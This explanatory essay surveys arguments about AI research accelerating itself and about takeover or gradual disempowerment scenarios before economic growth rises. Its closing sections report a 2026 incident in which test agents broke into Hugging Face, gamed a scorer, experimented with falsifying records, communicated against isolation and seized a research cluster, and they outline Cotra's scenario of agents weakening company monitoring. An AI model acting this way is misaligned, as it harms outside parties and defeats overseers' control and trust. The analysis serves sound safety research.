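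Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and that the pace could increase further. But he noted that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

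A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because a loop with just over half the necessary strength could eventually make progress more than twice as fast and then hold it at that pace. To show that progress had become self-sustaining, METR would need to find that the research gain from each new model was growing faster than the research was getting harder.

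### Growth spurts

Even if AI progress feeds on itself, it may not do so for long. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of AI research than at others, which could cause growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve the algorithm for only one of them. As with the software company that sped up its coding but not its testing, the first improvements are very valuable, but overall efficiency can at most double unless AI also learns to improve the other step.

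Some algorithms are also close to their maximum efficiency. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that. AI will probably make the fastest gains where it can check its work cheaply, such as in making existing models run faster. Progress will probably be slower in designing new kinds of model, because each idea needs an expensive test.

Anthropic's acceleration could be a spurt of this kind. Similar spurts have happened without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its public index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A change in training methods can speed up progress once without making it keep accelerating.

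### Naam, Garicano and Imas on diminishing returns

Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, he estimates that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate is fairly close to the calibration above when labour counts for only a third of research, since 3 percent a point is then a fifth of what the loop needs.

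He also uses OpenAI's figures to show how much help AI still needs. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human intervention 86 percent of the time. If an eight-hour project consisted of 32 such tasks and one failure ruined it, an agent would finish less than 1 percent of projects unaided. This estimate is too pessimistic because real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, but it shows why high scores on short tasks don't mean that an agent can do a researcher's job alone.

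The figures are less informative about the strength of the loop. A person who steps in every 15 minutes might still do several times as much work as before, and that gain counts toward the condition for acceleration whether or not the AI works alone. METR's report, published after Naam's essay, found a large acceleration at a company where people still lead most of the research.

In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that large numbers of agents mostly add speed. They solve many problems sooner, but each additional agent helps less and less with the hardest ones. This is a good objection to forecasts that treat a million copies of an AI researcher like a million human scientists. Copies of one model may keep trying the same things because they lack the variety of training and ideas found among human scientists.

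Imas and the economist Luis Garicano reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that they find AI progress has sped up but each further unit costs more. Their model of self-improvement suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Rising costs don't rule out an explosion, though. The return to research already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and Chan and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 1.9 comes from data in which ideas did get harder to find. Costs would also have risen if the companies had decided to buy progress sooner. Garicano and Imas make a strong case that money alone won't produce an explosion, but AI could still add research effort faster than the problems get harder.

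### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that raise output across the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration can hold even if AI gets no better at anything else.

Broad capabilities grow each year by the growth in algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the share of that growth that carries over to them. In a made-up example, efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 9, then in less than 7. The first doubling makes AI 10 percent better at most jobs, the second 5 percent and the third 2.5 percent. AI research speeds up throughout, but broad capabilities grow by 10 percent a year, then 6.7 percent, then 4.4 percent. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, efficiency growth has to rise by a larger factor than the share that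 carries over falls.

That share could fall because AI learns fastest from tasks with quick and reliable feedback. A program can measure within minutes whether a new algorithm runs faster, but nobody can tell that quickly whether a manager handled a dispute well or a treatment will keep a patient healthy for ten years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect acceleration to be narrow at first, with breakthroughs in mathematics but slow progress in messier work.

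Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks of the first sort. According to Infobae, METR warns that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the earlier speed-up on three of its four measures, but not on WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not trained for such conditions, which may be why progress did not accelerate.

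Narrow progress could also become broad suddenly. An AI system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from a few examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. A company could then give it an unfamiliar job and let it learn the skills there.

### Revenue that buys computing power

Revenue could extend the acceleration further than better algorithms can. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI still more capable. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does $20 or even $200 worth of work in that time. AI companies would then buy as many chips as anyone could make.

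The revenue loop adds to the strength of the core loop. In a simplified version of Cunningham and colleagues' formula, it contributes 6.5 times the proportional rise in income that comes with each index point. If the core loop has a strength of 0.56, the total exceeds one when income rises by more than about 7 percent per point. The required rise is smaller if the income also buys data and computing power for research.

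For a single company, 7 percent per point isn't much. Its income would have to nearly triple over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year. Better models were only one cause of that growth, and investors have so far paid for much of the computing power, but the company-level loop could plausibly be strong enough. The loop through the whole economy is far too weak, since GDP would also have had to nearly triple over those 16 points.

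AI companies could therefore speed up their research for some time while the economy hardly changed. But if training costs kept multiplying, they would eventually exceed what investors and customers can pay. Local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, may limit the companies sooner. To keep buying more computing power, they would at some point need AI that is worth paying for in most kinds of business, so a lasting acceleration in AI research may depend on AI spreading through the economy.

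### From mathematics and code to other jobs

Hanson asked in November how far superhuman skill at mathematics and code would carry over to other work. People who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard subjects easily too, so a country might do well to give its most important jobs to its best mathematics students. But it wouldn't get rich by teaching everyone mathematics and selling the world mathematical advice, which few people want to buy. He thinks AI's skill at mathematics and code could likewise do little for the economy.

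Whether faster AI research would spread to the economy depends on what intelligence consists of. If it is mostly a few general ways of learning, an AI system that mastered them through mathematics could quickly master law or logistics. But if it is mostly a large collection of separate skills, developers would have to teach AI each field in turn. Hanson thinks clever people mainly have better brain hardware, which lets them use the same inherited collection of skills as everyone else, but faster and more reliably. He expects even an explosion in AI's mathematical and coding ability to take decades to spread through the economy.

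Recent experience gives him some support. Naam points out that AI has been superhuman at chess and Go for years without gaining good judgment elsewhere. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years.

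But those firms mostly used much weaker AI than the best systems of late 2026, and large companies take a long time to reorganise. Language models are also far more general than chess programs. The Epoch index combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It is informative only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which suggests a good deal of shared ability, though mostly across tasks that a computer can set and mark.

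AI research may be similar enough to mathematics that AI can keep speeding it up. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas, and that both let AI check its answers and practise thousands of times. If Patel is right, AI could become an excellent AI researcher even if Hanson is right about most other jobs.

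An AI that excels at AI research might then weaken Hanson's conclusion, because it could train AI to do the other jobs. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of work and preparing AI for each takes 100 researcher-years. People would need 100,000 researcher-years to prepare AI for them all, which is a reason to expect decades of slow progress. A million such AIs could do the same work in about five weeks, if they could divide it up well and had the data they needed.

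Getting the data would be harder. Chan and colleagues note that in fields such as biology, AI may have to learn from slow, noisy or expensive real-world results. If AI needed six months of experience in each of the 1,000 kinds of work, it could gain it in all of them at once, but only where employers let it practise. Skills that seem impossible to teach quickly one after another might therefore spread within a few years. The pace would depend largely on how many hospitals, building sites and offices were willing to take on an AI system that was still learning.

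## Whether AI agents could take control before growth rises

People might lose control of AI before economic growth rises noticeably. Hospitals and construction companies can hold back a boom by refusing to adopt AI, but an agent that sought power might not need them to adopt it. It could work through a few companies, governments or computer networks while output grew at its usual rate.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives the fullest argument for this possibility. Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should care most about the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how the AI transition turns out. It could come when a developer releases a dangerous system, when training finishes, or even years earlier. He thinks people are more likely to lose influence gradually than in a single day.

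### Two abilities and two delays

More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return. Each requires AI with certain abilities and would come some time after AI gains them. Suppose AI able to transform the economy exists in 2030 but takes six years to spread, while AI able to take control appears in 2032 and needs only one year. People would lose control in 2033, three years before growth rises, even though the economically useful AI came first. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why both the abilities and the delays would match.

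He thinks growth would probably come later, for several reasons. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people. But a single system that cost a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction, and many governments could afford the $365 million a year. Firms also need years to design and test products, build factories and displace established competitors. Wars and political struggles can end sooner, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

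An AI system whose safety training had failed might take control without defeating anyone, as long as the authorities kept believing that the training had worked. Many respected people would already be telling them it had. In 2020, Kokotajlo could describe those who disagreed as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. That group is much larger now that OpenAI itself has paused training over a safety failure, so this route to control has become harder.

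Some of his routes don't involve an autonomous agent. Persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people never agree on safety measures. A company that dismissed the risks could use its latest AI to win the argument. Rival superpowers could keep their best systems secret, which would hold growth down while the danger increased.

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850, long after many of the conquered peoples had passed the point of no return.

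He therefore rejects Christiano's test of takeoff speed, which is based on the order in which doublings of output occur. He would ask what the world is like just before the point of no return: whether smaller failures have given people warning, how alarmed people are, how varied the AI systems are, how many projects are close to the frontier, and how strange life has become. In one of his scenarios, robots invented years earlier reach the market at the same time as much better technology, and growth jumps from 3 to 300 percent a year. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, although people had seen years of warnings.

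### Objections from the comments

One commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Even at the lower rate, a population would have grown more than 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered with figures in which world output grew as fast in some earlier centuries, but he accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

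The exchange also suggests that world output is a poor early indicator, because growth would probably rise first in a few leading countries. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced country's output would be a better measure, though he thought most of his arguments applied to it too. He considered AI companies' share prices significantly better than world output but not a great measure, because some of his arguments applied to them and others didn't. Share prices have given much more warning than output, rising with the AI boom while American growth hardly changed.

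Christiano discussed the essay with Kokotajlo and still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could put each generation to use before a substantially better one arrived. In the example above, cutting the economic delay from six years to two would make growth rise in 2032, a year before people lost control. Kokotajlo found this helpful, but it did not change his view much.

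Experience since then supports Kokotajlo on the economic delay, because most American firms still use AI little or not at all. But whether an agent could take control before growth rises also depends on how long it would need to do so, which nobody has measured.

### Factories, allies and rivals

On one view, growth would rise before AI agents could take control, because growth produces the robots they would need. Cortés conquered Mexico with ships and weapons that other people had made, and with thousands of local allies. An AI system would depend on people even more heavily, because they make its chips and run its power stations. If it got rid of them before robots could do this work, it would soon stop running. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI waits until 2030 to get rid of people for this reason.

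This is a good argument about extinction but a weaker one about control, because people could keep running the power stations for a system they could no longer correct. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects people to lose control before robots could defeat a united humanity, because they could lose it more easily in ways other than war.

Rival AI systems might hinder a takeover. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them, but systems of roughly equal strength could not. One commenter on Christiano's essay argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police each other. Every world leader could in theory launch a coup on the same day, for example, but they have no way to arrange it. Another commenter answered that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same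 period without any strong way to coordinate.

The first commenter then suggested that the outcome depends on how much power each AI system has. A group of systems would find it hard to cause a catastrophe that others opposed if each were about as powerful as a company, but fairly easy if each were as powerful as a country. AI systems would most likely become that powerful by running a large part of the economy, which favours the view that growth comes first. But a system that controlled an army, or the research of a leading AI company, might do so sooner.

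Christiano also expects people to have AI systems to defend them. His median forecast is that developers will make AI follow their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they fail, he thinks they will probably build systems that protect people from other AI for some time.

### Christiano's two stories

The first half of *What failure looks like* describes a failure in which nobody seizes power. Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Trial and error can show which message persuades a voter, but not whether the vote will help create the society the voter wants. In this scenario, as AI takes over more decisions, companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People fix such problems until the whole system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

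They also get richer for a time, and any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. So there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, which gives these systems a reason to perform well. Stricter tests of good behaviour may not help, because a system that only seems well behaved will also pass. At first the influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful. Eventually people depend on AI so heavily that society could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating.

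People could also lose control quietly, when military leaders give an order one day and their automated forces ignore it. In either scenario, people lose control suddenly after AI has gained power gradually, much as an army can grow stronger for years and then stage a coup in one night.

Both stories, and the one in Christiano's later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, take place in a world that already uses AI nearly everywhere, so growth would probably have risen before people lost control. But Christiano adds that if takeoff is fast enough, the same problems could occur inside a single AI laboratory. They could then become irreversible with the economy almost unchanged.

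### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, workers' pay equals about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend their rights. Ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it.

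AI could weaken all these pressures. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and harmful ideas could spread among machines even if they ruined the people who believed them. Weakening one pressure can also weaken others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them in wages. If output rises tenfold while labour's share falls to 6 percent, total wages are still 60 units. Workers can buy as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because their spending now directs only a small part of the economy. If AI companies then bid up the prices of land, energy and food threefold, the same wages buy a third as many necessities,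 and the disempowerment starts to become absolute.

The same thing can happen with moderate growth. If output only doubled, wages would still be 60 units after labour's share had fallen to 30 percent. Pay might even rise early in automation and collapse later, so the first years could be misleadingly comfortable. Shares or a public income could keep people rich for longer, but wouldn't make their work any more necessary.

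Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this account leaves out how people would respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) points out that all the feedback in it makes matters worse, while real societies also produce protest, political movements and conflict. People can also respond to a change before it happens. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and fear of advanced AI could similarly disrupt society, or redirect the technology, before such AI exists.

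Local opposition has already stopped some American data centres, so resistance is a real possibility. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect anyone who holds back to lose out to competitors who don't. That is plausible for one company or country acting alone, but less so if the main competitors agree to hold back together. Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the transition safer, though, because it could lead to a conflict between states, which is one of the shocks that could set off the collapse in Christiano's second story.

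The stories belong to different combinations of the two predictions:

| Story | Growth when people lose control | Role of autonomous superintelligent agents | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: takeover through politics or war | Ordinary | One or more take control | Agents without a phase shift |
| Kokotajlo: persuasion tools ruin public debate | Ordinary | None | Neither |
| Christiano: measurable goals | Probably fast | None at first | Phase shift alone, drifting towards both |
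| Christiano: influence-seeking systems | Probably fast | Many end up in control | Both |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Moderate or fast | None needed | Phase shift alone, or neither |

Christiano's first story is hard to classify. Its systems need not be simple tools, a point made in the LessWrong comment *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. People choose the systems' initial goals, but once nobody can understand or correct the systems, people direct them only nominally.

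People could lose control of the future even without either kind of fast takeoff, through the persuasion tools Kokotajlo describes or through the slower version of gradual disempowerment.

### The Hugging Face incident

Until 2026, this debate relied mostly on thought experiments and history. In July of that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack software broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet but ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. An internal research model carried out most of the attack.

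Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says that its customers' data was unaffected.

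The investigators found that most of the agents joined the attack to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test, but within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. They assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so days of effort did not improve their scores.

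The agents persisted in large part because some tasks were impossible or extremely hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among these. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

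The agents also influenced one another. One held back, noting that attacking an outside company was not part of its assignment, but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

One OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. An alert prompted an investigation on July 19, eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI says its existing monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but nobody had applied it to these tests.

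OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove confidential details. The evidence came almost entirely from July 7 to 13, and there was so much of it that the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they call these agents often unreliable. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards.

### From unauthorised action to loss of control

The incident happened while the economy was growing at an ordinary rate, so AI agents can act harmfully before an economic phase shift. It also supports Kokotajlo's suggestion that AI might learn to attack institutions before it can transform them. But the agents came nowhere near a point of no return. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model and delayed other training.

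The agents showed little sign of lasting goals of their own, and nearly everything they did was connected to passing the test. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions; those experiments were aimed at the scorer.

The best evidence on the other side is that some agents sacrificed their own chances to help the group. Several ended their runs early so that others could learn from the result. But they all had the same kind of test, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped most of them, so this is far from showing that they had a goal that persists across unrelated assignments.

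The group's project outlasted some of its members because agents could leave their work for others to continue. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. This weakens Drexler's reassurance that an agent with a short assignment has little reason to pursue power, because limiting how long each agent runs may not limit what a group of them can pursue.

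These agents were not superintelligent either. They found security flaws that nobody had known about, but they also spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist, and they disrupted one another's work. Still, they organised hundreds of participants within days, which is bad news for anyone who relies on AI systems to police each other. It would be worse if the agents had come from competing companies, but most were copies of one model.

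Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). To her, the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company by about February 2027. In her scenario, they could then draw newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring while staff handed over more of the research. They would gain control of armies and governments later, once these depended on the company's systems.

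In this story, people could lose control of AI research while the economy still looked normal. But the last step requires governments and armies to use AI very widely, and growth might have risen by then. One commenter doubted that most ways of taking over would be available within six months. Another wondered whether the agents had only been trying very hard to finish their task.

The second doubt seems right about July, but it doesn't rule out Cotra's scenario, because agents that only wanted a high score might also hide from people who would otherwise prevent them from getting it. In that scenario they would have to hide for months, whereas the July agents made little effort to escape human attention. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether agents would have gone further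 in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused their behaviour. So far, only OpenAI has analysed the July agents' training, because the earlier training incidents were outside the investigators' scope.
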